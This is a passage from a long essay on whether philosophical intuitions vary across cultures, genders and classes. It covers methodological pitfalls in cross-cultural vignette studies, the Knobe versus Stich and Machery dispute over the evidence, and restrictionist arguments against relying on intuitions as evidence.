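The standard safeguard is back-translation. One translator puts the story into Japanese, another who has not seen the original puts it back into English, and the team compares the two English versions. This catches omissions and plain mistakes. But it cannot show which of two Japanese verbs to use if a translator could reasonably turn both back into "know". A better test is to give some participants one verb and some the other, and see whether the result changes. Researchers can also include obvious cases of knowledge and ignorance, because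 if two groups disagree even about those, the words are a likely cause.

### Different habits with the same scale

Even a perfect translation leaves people free to use a rating scale in their own way. Suppose three groups rate how intentionally the chairman acted, from 1 to 7:

| Group | Harm case | Help case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

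Groups A and B give different ratings, but changing the story shifts both groups' ratings by the same amount. Knobe points to this kind of shared pattern in studies that report differences between groups. Researchers who used only the harm case would report that the two cultures disagree by a point, when Group B may simply prefer lower numbers.

Comparing effects can still mislead if groups use the scale differently. If people in Group C have the same opinions as those in Group A but dislike strong answers, they might go only half as far from the midpoint of 4. Their ratings would be 5 and 3.5, and the effect would be half as large even though the two groups agree about the chairman. Research that Cullen cites has found that people in individualist cultures tend to use the ends of a scale more, while people in collectivist cultures are more inclined to agree with whatever statement they are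 given.

A simple model separates the two habits:

answer = *a* + *b* × opinion + noise

Here *a* is a group's starting point on the scale, and *b* is how far its answers move when its opinions change. Group B has a lower *a* than Group A. Group C has a smaller *b*, and a different *a* that keeps its answers centred on 4. If *b* is the same in two groups, researchers can compare how much a change in the story matters to each. To compare average ratings, they also need *a* to be the same. For either comparison, the question must be about the same thing in each group. Psychologists call these conditions measurement equivalence, or measurement invariance.

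Researchers can test whether questions measure the same thing in different cultures only when they have several questions about the same topic, so most of this research concerns questionnaires rather than single vignettes. In *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*, Iurino and Saucier (2018) found that the questionnaire's five-part structure did not hold up well across those countries. They point out that in a key earlier study supporting the questionnaire, 80% of participants were American, all spoke English, and the average participant had finished college.

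*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports better results from 30 societies, but the questions were still not equally good indicators of the five concerns in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, which means that *b* differed in the model above. One remedy is to develop the questions in many countries from the start, as Atari and colleagues did for their newer questionnaire.

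Trolley research has the same gap. Bago and his colleagues measured utilitarian attitudes with unvalidated translations of a questionnaire, 15 of which other researchers later examined. The trolley dilemmas themselves are harder to check, because each participant usually answers only one or two. Researchers can at least test whether a difference between cultures persists across several stories with the same structure and across different answer formats.

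The numbering of a response scale can also affect people's answers. Cullen describes an experiment by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, who asked people how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves below the midpoint. On a scale from −5 to 5, with the same words at each end, only 13% did. The negative numbers apparently led people to read "not at all successful" as failure. If two research sites number their scales differently, the numbering alone can produce what looks like a cultural difference.

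### Who speaks for a country?

Researchers often write "Americans" or "Chinese participants" when they mean students at one university or people who take surveys online. If the two samples also differ in age, education or class, a difference caused by one of these can look like a national difference.

A study that compares different social classes in two countries can greatly exaggerate the difference between the countries. Haidt, Koller and Dias asked people in Philadelphia and Recife whether offensive but harmless acts were wrong everywhere. The higher-class group in Philadelphia and the lower-class group in Recife differed by 56 points, but groups of the same class in the two cities differed by at most 12.

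Sampling only students can also hide a difference between cultures, because students in different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries. The best remedy is a random sample of each population, but this is expensive. Two cheaper options are to match the samples for age, sex and education, or to recruit two very different groups within each country and see whether they agree.

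Testing everyone in English restricts the sample further by excluding people who don't know the language and favouring those with more international schooling. It also removes any difference that depends on the local words. Mizumoto could not have compared the Japanese and English expressions for "know how" if he had asked only in English. In a 2024 interview on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Ivar Hannikainen, who led the 20-country study of free will, raised the concern that most current studies use English on Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and may not represent people who speak other languages.

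Participants should therefore answer in their first language where possible. If they can't, a comparison group helps, such as the other non-native English speakers in Gold's experiment with the orphans' meals.

### What the researchers seem to want

The 2001 story about Dave, who predicts coin tosses from a "special feeling", always puts those two words in quotation marks. Cullen noticed that this could suggest the researchers don't think much of Dave's feelings. Dave is right only half the time, so most people would probably deny that he knows how the coin will land even without the quotation marks. Still, hints like this can make groups seem to agree more than they otherwise would.

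Researchers can also build their expectations into a study without noticing. In one experiment, undergraduates received, at random, one of two hypotheses about which mental states people attribute to groups. They then wrote sentences to test it, and online participants rated how natural the sentences sounded. The ratings tended to support whichever hypothesis the writer had received.

Researchers can have someone who doesn't know the prediction write or choose the stories. Politeness requires different checks, because participants in some cultures may be more reluctant to contradict a researcher or admit an unpopular opinion. A neutral person can hand out anonymous questionnaires. Researchers can also reverse the question for half of the participants, so that a habit of saying yes raises apparent support for a view in one half and lowers it in the other. They can include plainly false statements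 too, as Li's team did in its study of names.

### Neighbouring countries are not separate evidence

Many studies test whether a particular trait explains why countries differ, using each country as one data point. The usual statistical tests assume that these data points are independent, but neighboring countries exchange people and ideas, and countries with a common ancestry inherit similar customs. Counting Norway, Sweden and Denmark as three independent cases can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

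Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured this risk by simulating data for 236 nations. They created pairs of traits that had no effect on each other but were similar in nearby nations or in nations with related languages. An ordinary analysis should find a false relationship about 5% of the time. The rate reached 77% when both traits clustered strongly by geography and 36% when they clustered strongly by language ancestry.

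The team then reanalysed 12 published correlations between countries, six about economic development and six about cultural values. After the team controlled for geography and language, half were compatible with no relationship, including two of the six about values. None of the 12 came from a vignette study. Claessens and his colleagues also stress that they reanalysed only a simple version of each result and so cannot reject the original claims.

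The correlation between relational mobility and willingness to sacrifice one person calls for the same caution because it came mostly from six Asian countries. If those countries share both traits because of a common history, they provide less evidence than six unrelated countries would. Similarly, participants in 42 countries ranked the switch, loop and footbridge cases in the same order, but their results are not 42 independent confirmations of that ranking.

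Comparing countries only within the same continent is a common remedy, but in the simulations it still gave false positives 35% of the time when geographical clustering was strong. Claessens and colleagues recommend statistical models in which two countries are expected to be more similar the closer they are or the more closely their languages are related. These models removed the false positives due to language ancestry and greatly reduced those due to strong geographical clustering, though the rate was still 23%.

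*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns against applying even these controls automatically. Its simulations show that a default control can remove bias, improve precision, do nothing, reduce precision or introduce new bias. For example, if relational mobility affects moral judgments and varies mainly between regions, a researcher who compares only neighbouring countries discards most of the evidence. The article advises researchers to set out what they think causes what before choosing controls.

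In a reply to critics, *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, Claessens and his colleagues maintain that the controls most researchers use still leave too many false positives. The two sides disagree only a little. A researcher needs a reason for each control beyond its use by other researchers.

### Twenty chances to be wrong

Suppose a team compares how two cultures respond to 20 vignettes, and the cultures do not differ on any of them. If the comparisons are independent and use the usual 5% significance threshold, each has a 95% chance of showing no significant difference. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the team published only a vignette that showed a significant difference, it would seem to have found a cultural difference.

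The calculation changes somewhat when the same people answer all the questions, because their answers are related. A stricter threshold for each comparison, like the one the Georgia State team used, guards against such false positives. But setting it requires knowing how many comparisons were made, which was the problem with the original reports of differences between women and men.

Selective publication can have the same effect even when every team is honest. If 20 teams each run one study and journals publish only the one that finds a significant difference, readers never hear about the 19 that found none.

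A small study can exaggerate a real difference between groups. With 25 people in each group and answers split roughly evenly, a gap has to reach about 28 percentage points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, any such study that finds a significant gap in the right direction will report one of at least about 28 points, nearly three times the true size. This is one reason to expect a striking result from a small early study to shrink when another team repeats the study.

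In a discussion of Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, one contributor wrote that many reported demographic differences had failed to replicate. Others replied that researchers had retested very few of them, and that smaller effects are harder to reproduce. Selective publication would lead to such failures, but a few well-known ones cannot show how common the problem is.

Preregistration is the best protection against selective reporting. Some journals go further and accept a study based on its plan, so the result cannot affect whether it is published. Readers can then count all the comparisons, including those that showed no difference.

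### When a study finds no difference

It is easy to mistake a result that is not statistically significant for evidence that two groups agree. Cullen came close to making this mistake himself in an experiment on the order in which people read stories. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that people were slightly more willing to say that the man with the rewired brain knows the temperature right after reading about Dave and his coin. Cullen suspected that participants thought they were supposed to compare the two men.

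Cullen therefore told people in two Melbourne cafés that he was testing questions for a future survey and asked them to consider each one independently. The 26 people who read about Dave first gave the man with the rewired brain an average of 2.58 out of 5 for knowledge, and the 24 who had not read about Dave gave him 2.50. The difference was not significant, and Cullen wrote that the effect seemed to disappear, though he called the data preliminary.

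With only 50 people, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.6 points either way, so the order of the stories could still have shifted answers by half a point. Other researchers could not consistently reproduce the original effect in three later experiments, so there may have been little for Cullen to explain.

Equivalence testing is a better way to show that two groups agree. Researchers decide on the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 percentage points. They then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction, usually by checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between −10 and 10.

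Suppose researchers decide that a difference of less than 10 percentage points between two groups is too small to matter, and then find that 60% of one group and 57% of the other say that Bob knows. With 200 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 11 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 in each, it runs from about −1 to 7, and the researchers can conclude that any difference is smaller than 10 points. They have to choose this limit before seeing the data, because afterwards they could always find one that the data satisfy.

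### A checklist for readers

- **Words:** Did participants answer in their first language, and did the team try more than one translation of the key word?
- **Understanding:** Did people accept the story as written, and did the groups fail the checks equally often?
- **Comparison:** Do the groups differ in their average answers, or in how they respond when the story changes?
- **Samples:** Do the groups also differ in age, education or class?
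- **Expectations:** Could participants guess which answer the researchers wanted?
- **Countries:** If the study correlates traits across countries, does it allow for neighbours and shared ancestry?
- **Selection:** How many vignettes and comparisons were there, and did the team announce them in advance?
- **No difference:** How large a gap can the data rule out?

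## Taken together, are intuitions mostly shared or mostly different?

Researchers who know the same studies disagree about whether intuitions are mostly shared. In 2019 Joshua Knobe, who discovered that people judge harmful side effects more intentional than helpful ones, argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across demographic groups. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied that he had badly misdescribed the evidence. Oddly, each side has produced some of the other's best examples. Stich and Machery led the project that found the Gettier verdict in many countries, and the effect Knobe discovered is reversed in Samoa.

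### Thirty studies against a hundred

Knobe cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants in all. In some, researchers found that an effect first seen in Western participants also appeared in other cultures. In others, they found adult patterns in young children. The rest were replications, most of which failed to find reported differences between cultures or between women and men.

Knobe's argument depends on how unexpected the agreement is. He later said that nobody would be astonished to learn that people everywhere think parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, because that judgment is central to how people live. But hardly anyone outside philosophy discusses Gettier cases, he argued, so there was good reason to expect cultures to judge them differently. He complained that philosophers writing about experimental philosophy discussed only the differences.

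Stich and Machery answered with a table of 100 studies that each report a demographic difference, and accused Knobe of cherry-picking. Only four of the papers in their table appear in his references. They also accused him of selectively reporting results from within a paper. Knobe mentioned a team's finding that people in different cultures give similar answers about whether moral claims are objectively true, but omitted its finding that answers differ by age.

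They thought researchers still knew very little about how widespread or stable the differences are, and they did not conclude that intuitions mostly differ. They feared that anyone persuaded by Knobe would stop studying the question.

### What the totals count

Stich and Machery count over 40 million participants in total. Nearly 99% of that total comes from the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, which they enter as 39,610,000 "subjects". That figure is the number of decisions people made on the site, and one visitor could make many. Stich and Machery call the total misleading and note that excluding the three largest studies leaves 93,000 participants. The other two of these studies used questionnaires about moral values, which they describe as a borderline case of intuition.

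Even the 93,000 probably includes 7,263 people twice, because two papers by the same pair of psychologists each have that many participants.

The table also covers much more than Knobe meant by demographic groups. Just under half of its entries concern culture, alone or with another factor. About a quarter concern only personality, thinking style or a similar trait. Ten entries report differences in the Knobe effect. Knobe had mentioned none of these, but only two compare cultures.

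Neither side's count shows how common differences are. Stich and Machery collected studies that reported a difference and stopped at 100. If researchers had made 150 comparisons to get those 100 differences, groups would usually differ, but if they had made 2,000, chance alone would have produced about 100. Knobe does not describe a systematic search either.

Some papers could count as evidence for either side. Knobe cites Kim and Yuan's failure to reproduce the cultural difference in the car story as evidence of agreement, but Stich and Machery include the same paper in their table of differences because of a result in a footnote. The table also includes Hauser and his colleagues' analysis of the Moral Sense Test as evidence of a gender difference, although the paper's title calls moral judgments "robust" across gender.

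### Which results had anyone checked?

Knobe relied heavily on failed replications. Stich and Machery point out that all the results that failed to replicate came from just two papers, the 2001 study of culture and knowledge and the 2013 paper on gender. Both papers challenged the use of intuitions as evidence, so they attracted people who wanted to test them, while studies that found agreement did not. As far as Stich and Machery knew, no one had published an attempt to replicate any of the cross-cultural or child studies Knobe cited.

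They are right that this could bias the record, since a finding of agreement cannot fail to replicate if nobody repeats the study. But they understated how much researchers had rechecked such findings. Knobe cites three papers, published between 2009 and 2015, that repeated and extended an experiment on children's judgments of intention. Machery's own team had followed its four-country Gettier study with one at 24 sites. The 2024 multilab replication later found an effect of luck again.

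Some findings outside the two provocative papers have also failed to replicate. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), Knobe describes a study that found no sign of a suspected age difference in intuitions about a real barn surrounded by fakes. He also withdraws a result he published with three colleagues in 2009, that how easily people feel disgust predicts some of their judgments about intention. A later replication found no such link. The 2009 paper is in Stich and Machery's table, although they say the table contains no study that failed to replicate.

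Other differences have held up in repeated tests. The best example is the average gap between Westerners and East Asians in intuitions about names. The difference over the zebra in the zoo has also reappeared in a larger sample.

### A replication project with a broader sample

Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018) describe the X-Phi Replicability Project in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*. Twenty teams in eight countries, with Knobe and Machery among the participants, repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy. To avoid choosing only controversial results, the researchers selected the most cited paper and two others at random for almost every year from 2003 to 2015, with a few substitutions where a study was too hard to repeat.

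The teams judged that 31 of the 40 studies (78%) had replicated. On a stricter test, which a study failed if its original effect was too large to fit the new data, 24 of 34 (71%) passed. A similar project in psychology had a replication rate of between 36% and 47%. But the success rate depended heavily on what a study compared.

| What the study compared | Studies | Replicated | Average original effect | Average effect in replication |
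|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different stories or questions | 31 | 90% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Different situations, with the same story | 4 | 25% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Different kinds of people | 4 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The effects are correlations, and the remaining study analysed text from the internet instead of questioning people.

The first row shows that changing a story usually changes people's answers in a repeatable way, but not that this happens in every culture. In 24 studies, the original team questioned students or passers-by and the new team questioned people online. Twenty of these studies replicated, but students and online workers can easily come from the same culture.

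The last row includes too few studies to support any general conclusion. With one success in four, the true replication rate for studies of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The three failures are also hard to interpret, as members of the project and others argued on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site.

One study failed to replicate because the original researchers had reported that personality made no difference, and the replication found that it did. The 2004 study of names also failed to replicate. Justin Sytsma, who had helped show that its question was ambiguous, pointed out that most of the successful replications had used clearer wording.

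The third was a study linking people's views about love to their views about names. The replication had 422 participants, enough for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. Machery objected that original effects are usually exaggerated. He calculated that if the true effect was about half as large, the replication had only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Jonathan Phillips, another member of the project, put the chance at 83%, but Machery noticed that Phillips had entered 422 as the size of each group instead of the whole sample. In *Love and Power*, Machery, Grau and Pury (2020) reanalysed the data and concluded that the replication had probably failed because it was too small.

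Knobe agreed that four studies could not settle the matter, but thought the pattern was typical of the wider record. He also asked whether a real difference would still matter to philosophy if it was much smaller than researchers had first reported. The same question applies to the table, where a correlation of 0.12 means that the kind of person answering accounts for only about 1% of the variation in answers. Changes to the story, with an average correlation of 0.39, account for about 15%.

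### What does "robust" mean?

In his reply to Stich and Machery, Knobe accepts that demographic differences exist and praises their work on the subject. He says he meant that a pattern found in one group tends to appear in others, even where the groups also differ significantly, not that researchers had failed to find differences.

For example, researchers asked more than 2,000 people in 19 countries to imagine disagreeing with someone about whether a thing was beautiful. Participants could say that only one of them was correct, that both were, or that it made no sense to talk about correctness. Stich and Machery include the study in their table because regions differed in how many people chose each answer. Knobe counts it as evidence of agreement because the least popular answer in every region was that only one person was correct.

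Knobe attributes some exceptions to the particular story used. Kim and Yuan found that Chinese participants showed the usual asymmetry in most stories, but not when asked what an onlooker knew about the mayor's contract. Knobe suggests that they may think differently about mayors, not about knowledge. He offers a similar explanation for Samoa, where the effect of the village chief's rank gives it some support.

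But if this kind of explanation is used too freely, the claim that intuitions are shared becomes almost impossible to refute, since one can nearly always find some detail that two cultures might see differently. The explanation is also of limited help to a philosopher who tests a theory against one case, because the argument works only if people agree about that case.

In the 2021 paper, Knobe adds that groups can be alike in how divided they are. In the 20-country study of free will, for example, people in different regions were similarly divided, about half and half overall, over whether Bill acted freely. Knobe points out that about half of the participants must be wrong, since Bill either acted freely or did not. Intuitions that are "stable" in this sense need not be widely shared or true.

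He concedes that personality and thinking style are linked to some intuitions, though he thinks philosophers should discuss those links separately. He also accepts Stich and Machery's point that professional philosophers are a group whose intuitions sometimes differ from other people's.

The two sides therefore disagree more about which comparison matters than about the data. When researchers change a story, answers usually move in the same direction in different groups, which supports Knobe. The clearest example is the switch, loop and footbridge dilemmas, which had the same order of approval across 42 countries. The share of people giving each answer often varies between groups, especially on moral questions, which supports Stich and Machery. Well-supported reversals are much rarer, but they include the Samoan chief and the harmless offences that divided social classes.

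### What young children think

Some of Knobe's evidence comes from children. In 2006 he and two colleagues told three- to five-year-olds about Andy, who brings home a frog. Some children heard that Andy knows the frog will make his friend Janine happy, and others heard that he knows it will upset her. The experimenters told both groups that Andy does not care how Janine will feel, then asked them whether he cares.

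Most three-year-olds said that Andy cares, even though they had just heard that he doesn't. Four-year-olds generally got this right, and they were already more inclined to say that Andy upset Janine on purpose than that he made her happy on purpose. According to Knobe, children show the same asymmetry as adults as soon as they can understand a story about someone who does not care.

Another example concerns general statements. If 30% of a kind of tool called a "kren" are dangerous, adults tend to agree that "krens are dangerous". If 30% are wonderful instead, they are less willing to agree that "krens are wonderful". This difference also appears when krens are animals, but not when they are a group of people. Young children show the same pattern, including the exception for people, and psychologists do not know why.

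Four- and five-year-olds also share adults' reluctance to say that someone who feels good but lives a morally bad life is truly happy. Chinese adults share it too.

### Why would people agree?

Seeing the right answer might explain why people agree about a Gettier case, but it cannot explain why they share mistakes. In research that Knobe describes, people in seven countries were more willing to agree that some laws *are* kept secret than that there *could be* secret laws. This is a mistake because secret laws must be possible if they exist.

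Knobe thinks it plausible that such patterns are innate. Adults do not teach four-year-olds about side effects or krens, and the same odd patterns turn up in cultures with different languages and traditions. In the 2021 paper, though, he says he has no idea why intuitions are so stable.

Four-year-olds have already had years to learn from other people, which is one problem for the innate explanation. They hear adults ask "Did you do that on purpose?" far more often about a broken cup than about a kind act, and could pick up the asymmetry from that without anyone teaching it as a rule.

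Cultural differences can also appear early in childhood. In the study of names, American and Chinese children already gave different answers about the dogs Max and Pickles by age seven. They were much more likely to have learned different ways of speaking or of taking another person's point of view than to have been born with different intuitions. So appearing early is not enough to show that an intuition is innate.

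*A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes* proposes that humans evolved abilities that develop reliably and adapt their minds to the culture they grow up in. If so, two cultures could produce similar intuitions because children in both face similar problems, such as working out whom to believe and whom to blame. The article warns against generalising to the whole species, even from reliable psychological findings.

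Some of the agreement among adults may come from schooling, because many participants in international studies are students, but schooling cannot explain four-year-olds' judgments about Andy and his frog.

Knobe also suggests that some topics vary more than others because parents talk to children about morality and religion, which lets cultures pass on different views about them, but don't talk to them about Gettier cases. This fits the finding that differences are larger over harmless offences than over Gettier cases, but it doesn't fit the results for names, since parents don't teach theories of reference either.

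## Does variation show that intuitions cannot be trusted?

Suppose a philosopher bases a theory of knowledge on her verdict about a case, then learns that most people in another culture give the opposite verdict. She defends hers by saying that it is self-evidently right and that everyone around her shares it. Egler's *Who's Afraid of Cognitive Diversity?* uses an example like this to show why variation seems to threaten trust in intuitions. Whether the verdict strikes her as self-evident seems to depend on where she grew up, and she has no obvious reason to think that people from there judge such cases more accurately than people from elsewhere.

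Restrictionists are philosophers who conclude from such findings that the profession should restrict or abandon its use of intuitions as evidence. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Philosophers use intuitions about cases as evidence for and against theories.
2. Many of the intuitions that researchers have tested vary with the culture or class of the person judging, or with how the researchers present the story.
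3. Culture, class and presentation have no bearing on whether the verdict is true.
4. Intuitions that vary with irrelevant factors are not good enough to serve as evidence.
5. The tested cases are typical, so intuitions about most other cases probably vary too.
6. Philosophers should therefore not rely on an intuition about a case unless they know that it is an exception.

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg stated the fourth step in 2008: "Such sensitivity to irrelevant factors undermines intuitions' status as evidence." They had found that verdicts about the man with the rewired brain depended on which story people read first. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to reproduce that result, but restrictionists have other examples. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen rejects the first step because he denies that philosophers characteristically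 rely on intuitions as evidence.

Some restrictionists do not take the last step. In *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, Hawke and Schoonen (2020) count Machery as a radical because he wants philosophers to give up the method of cases, and Weinberg as a moderate because he thinks the results show only that philosophers need experiments to find out which intuitions to trust.

### How might variation do damage?

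A bathroom scale that reads 100 grams heavier on carpet is still a good scale, even though its reading varies with something irrelevant to your weight. So the fourth step needs an account of why variation makes intuitions bad evidence, and Machery offers three.

In his argument from unreliability, Machery imagines picking one answer at random from everyone's answers to a question about a case. If that answer is little more likely to be right than a coin toss, he counts judgments about the case as unreliable, and so as poor evidence.

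Another of Machery's arguments concerns epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to judge a question. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic get different totals for a restaurant bill, neither should insist on their own figure until they have checked. Machery thinks that people who disagree about a case are in the same position, except that they have no way to check the answer. He concludes that both should suspend judgment, and he calls the argument Dogmatism because refusing to do so would be dogmatic.

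His remaining argument, Parochialism, applies if the groups only seem to disagree because each uses a word such as "knowledge" for a different concept. A philosopher who consults her own intuitions then learns only about her own group's concept, and she needs a reason to think it deserves more study than anyone else's. Margot Strohminger, reviewing *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, describes Dogmatism and Parochialism as a dilemma, since Dogmatism applies if the disagreement is genuine and Parochialism applies if it is not.

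### The arithmetic of unreliability

Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of an equally large group say yes to the same question. Overall, 55% of people say yes and 45% say no. If the question has one correct answer, at most 55% of people are right.

Now suppose the figures are 80% and 65%. Overall, 72.5% say yes, so at most 72.5% of the answers can be right. The maximum for the first group alone was 80%, so including the second group lowered it by only 7.5 points.

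More generally, let *w* be the first group's share of the population, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of the two groups who say yes. The overall share who say yes is

*p* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

and the ceiling is whichever is larger, *p* or 1 − *p*. When two groups of equal size lean the same way, the ceiling is the average of their majorities. When they lean opposite ways, the majorities partly cancel out, and the ceiling stays below 75% even if one group is unanimous. At least one majority must also be wrong, whereas in a level difference both may be right. Restrictionists therefore get a lot of help from reversals and very little from small level differences.

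The size of the gap between groups can be misleading. In an example from Hawke and Schoonen, 100% of one group and 70% of the other say yes, so the groups differ by 30 points even though 85% of people overall say yes. In another, 52% of one group and 48% of the other say yes, so the groups hardly differ, but a randomly chosen answer is no better than a coin toss.

The ceiling is lower the more evenly people divide overall, whether the division is between cultures or within one. Comparing groups matters mainly because it can reveal a division that nobody inside one group would notice. A philosopher in the 80% group who asks her colleagues and students will find plenty of agreement, and won't guess that the ceiling for the whole population is 55%.

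The measure also depends, oddly, on the relative sizes of the groups. If the first group were nine times as large as the second, the ceiling in the 80% and 30% example would rise from 55% to 75%, although nobody's judgment had improved. For the same reason, a reversal in a country as small as Samoa barely affects the measure.

The argument from disagreement depends less on how many people hold each view, because Samoans may be as well placed as anyone to judge what a chief did intentionally. But the argument hardly needs demographic differences, since people within every culture disagree about most cases. Its main principle, that people should suspend judgment when their peers disagree with them, is also disputed. Some philosophers think that peers who disagree may each reasonably keep their own view. If those philosophers are peers too, anyone who accepts the principle in general seems bound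 to suspend judgment about the principle itself.

Feltz and Cokely argue more modestly that the claims a philosopher endorses depend at least partly on her personality, because philosophers use intuitions as some evidence for their claims and some of those intuitions vary with personality. This conclusion follows however small the effect is. Even the weak link between extraversion and answers about free will could incline a philosopher towards one theory without making most people's verdicts unreliable.

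### Do the groups mean the same thing?

The American philosopher Ernest Sosa suggested that some differences in philosophical surveys arise because groups use the same word for different things. A Briton who says that chips are best hot and an American who prefers them cold may not disagree about any food, because "chips" means fries in Britain and crisps in America. Likewise, if two groups use "know" differently, both can be right. In the example where 80% of one group and 30% of the other say yes, yes could be the correct answer in the first group and no in the second. Then 80% of the first group and 70% of the second would be right, an average of 75%, and the reversal between groups would not in itself make the answers less accurate.

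Restrictionists can answer with Machery's charge of parochialism. Most philosophers who study knowledge want to understand knowledge itself, and would be disappointed to learn that they had only described how people like them use the word "knowledge".

Sosa's suggestion also needs evidence in each case, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any reversal. There is evidence in some cases, such as the English and Japanese expressions for knowing how to do something. The suggestion is also plausible for the Gödel case, where American and Chinese participants seem to have taken different points of view on the question. There is less to explain in Gettier cases, because groups mostly lean toward the same answer.

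### Would the argument discredit all judgment?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that people judge Gettier cases with the same abilities they use every day to judge who knows what. An argument against those abilities could therefore undermine everyday judgments about knowledge too. Hawke and Schoonen give an example in which you see Sam read in the *New York Times* that Clinton lost the election, and you judge that Sam now knows the result. You can't easily rule out that your fondness for Sam or for the newspaper influenced you. If that possibility alone were enough to discredit a judgment, you would have to give up this one as well.

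Weinberg replied to this kind of worry in 2007 with a standard that he thinks eyesight meets and philosophical intuition does not. Both make mistakes, but people are good at catching the mistakes of their eyes. He calls a source of evidence "hopeful" to the extent that we can detect and correct its errors. Perrin, in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, sets out the four marks of a hopeful source:

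- **External corroboration:** we can check it against something else, as when touch confirms what we see.
- **Internal coherence:** it gives the same result to different people and at different times.
- **Detectability of margins:** we can tell when it is likely to fail, as we can with sight in the dark.
- **Theoretical illumination:** we have a scientific account of how it works.

Weinberg thought that philosophers' use of intuitions failed to do well on any of the four. Philosophers had nothing outside philosophy to check their intuitions against, no agreed way to report how sure they were, and no good account of where intuitions come from. As evidence that intuitions lacked coherence, he cited the cultural and class differences over Gettier cases, many of which later failed to replicate. He exempted logic and mathematics, where people can cross-check their intuitions in several ways.

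Perrin objects that, by the same standard, perception could not be trusted either. For example, Lucy sees a red fire engine, while Jimmy, who is colour-blind, sees a rusty brown one. People check their senses mainly by using their senses, and they trusted their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work.

The last of these points is a good reason not to demand a scientific account before trusting a source. But the fire engine example supports Weinberg, because an optician can test Jimmy to find out which of the two has the problem. Symons quotes the philosopher Helen Beebee on the lack of such a test in philosophy: "one cannot, unfortunately, make an appointment with the intuition-equivalent of an optician".

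Weinberg later argued that even very reliable intuitions might not be enough. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, imagines a device that tells acids from bases and is right 95% of the time. It always gives the same reading for the same sample, so repeating a test does not help. There are 15 samples, and for every possible combination of acids and bases there is one theory that predicts it. At the start all these theories are equally likely. The device reads "acid" 15 times, which exactly one theory predicted. The probability that this theory is true is still only

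0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

because one wrong reading anywhere would make it false. Philosophers who reject a theory of knowledge over a single counterexample run a similar risk, since the verdict that sank the theory might be one of the rare mistakes.

A device that is right only 51% of the time can be very useful if its errors are independent and unbiased. After roughly 6,800 readings of one sample, the majority reading would be right about 95% of the time. Survey answers are unlikely to be that independent, because people who share a language or upbringing may also share a mistake.

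On this view, philosophers need better ways to catch errors, however reliable intuitions are on average. In *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy*, Weinberg argues that some of these methods must come from the sciences, though he does not ask philosophers to certify every intuition before using it.

Machery has more trouble limiting his argument, because his conclusion is broader. In her review, Strohminger points out that he counts any actual or imagined situation that a philosopher judges as a "case". His own verdicts about surveys, such as that an influence is large enough to make judgments unreliable, then seem to be judgments about cases, and he does not show that they are reliable. He could limit "cases" to examples like Gettier's, but Strohminger argues that much influential philosophy does not depend on those. In *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, Dixon likewise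 argues that the premises of the unreliability argument, once made precise, are either self-defeating or unjustified.

### Could one group be better placed?

Egler argues that one group's errors need not count against another's judgments, using the example of a laboratory that buys 100 microscopes of type A and 100 of type B. Type A shows a molecule as round and type B shows it as oval. Only half of the microscopes can be right, so on Machery's measure they are unreliable as a whole. The supplier then reports that the lenses in type B make round things look oval, so type B's errors need not count against type A.

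This is a sound objection to treating the overall ceiling as conclusive. But the laboratory learned from the supplier which microscopes were faulty, and could not have worked it out from the disagreement alone. With intuitions, researchers would likewise need separate evidence that one group had misunderstood the story or reasoned badly.

Egler thinks they sometimes have it. He cites the argument by Izumi and colleagues that the translated answers to the Gödel question were ambiguous in Japanese, which would explain why East Asians seemed to favour descriptivism. If that is right, however, the apparent cultural difference is partly due to translation, and nobody has shown that East Asians are worse at judging what names refer to. The argument also doesn't explain why many Westerners gave the same answer in English.

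His other example concerns free will. He cites evidence that many people who think someone in a determined universe can be responsible have misunderstood determinism. Many who think the opposite have misunderstood it too, so both sides may need to correct their understanding.

A philosopher could claim to belong to the better-placed group because of her training, but she would need evidence for that too.

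Egler also argues that two groups can disagree without either being irrational. Palaeontologists have disagreed about whether an asteroid or volcanoes killed the dinosaurs, partly because some prefer a simpler theory and others one that explains more of the evidence. Standards for knowledge might differ in a similar way. Egler imagines Stefano, who takes a tin of chickpeas from the cupboard and says he knows what is in it, even after wondering whether foreign spies have swapped the chickpeas for stones. It might be reasonable for people who live where mistakes are deadly to deny that he knows, and for people in safer places to agree that he does.

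That could explain the best-supported cultural differences over knowledge, which concern how much weight people give to unlikely doubts. But it does more to show that the people are reasonable than that their verdicts are correct. If there is one correct standard for knowledge, one of the communities is still mistaken about Stefano. If each community's standard is correct for its own members, they don't really disagree, and the worry about parochialism returns.

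### From a few cases to all of them

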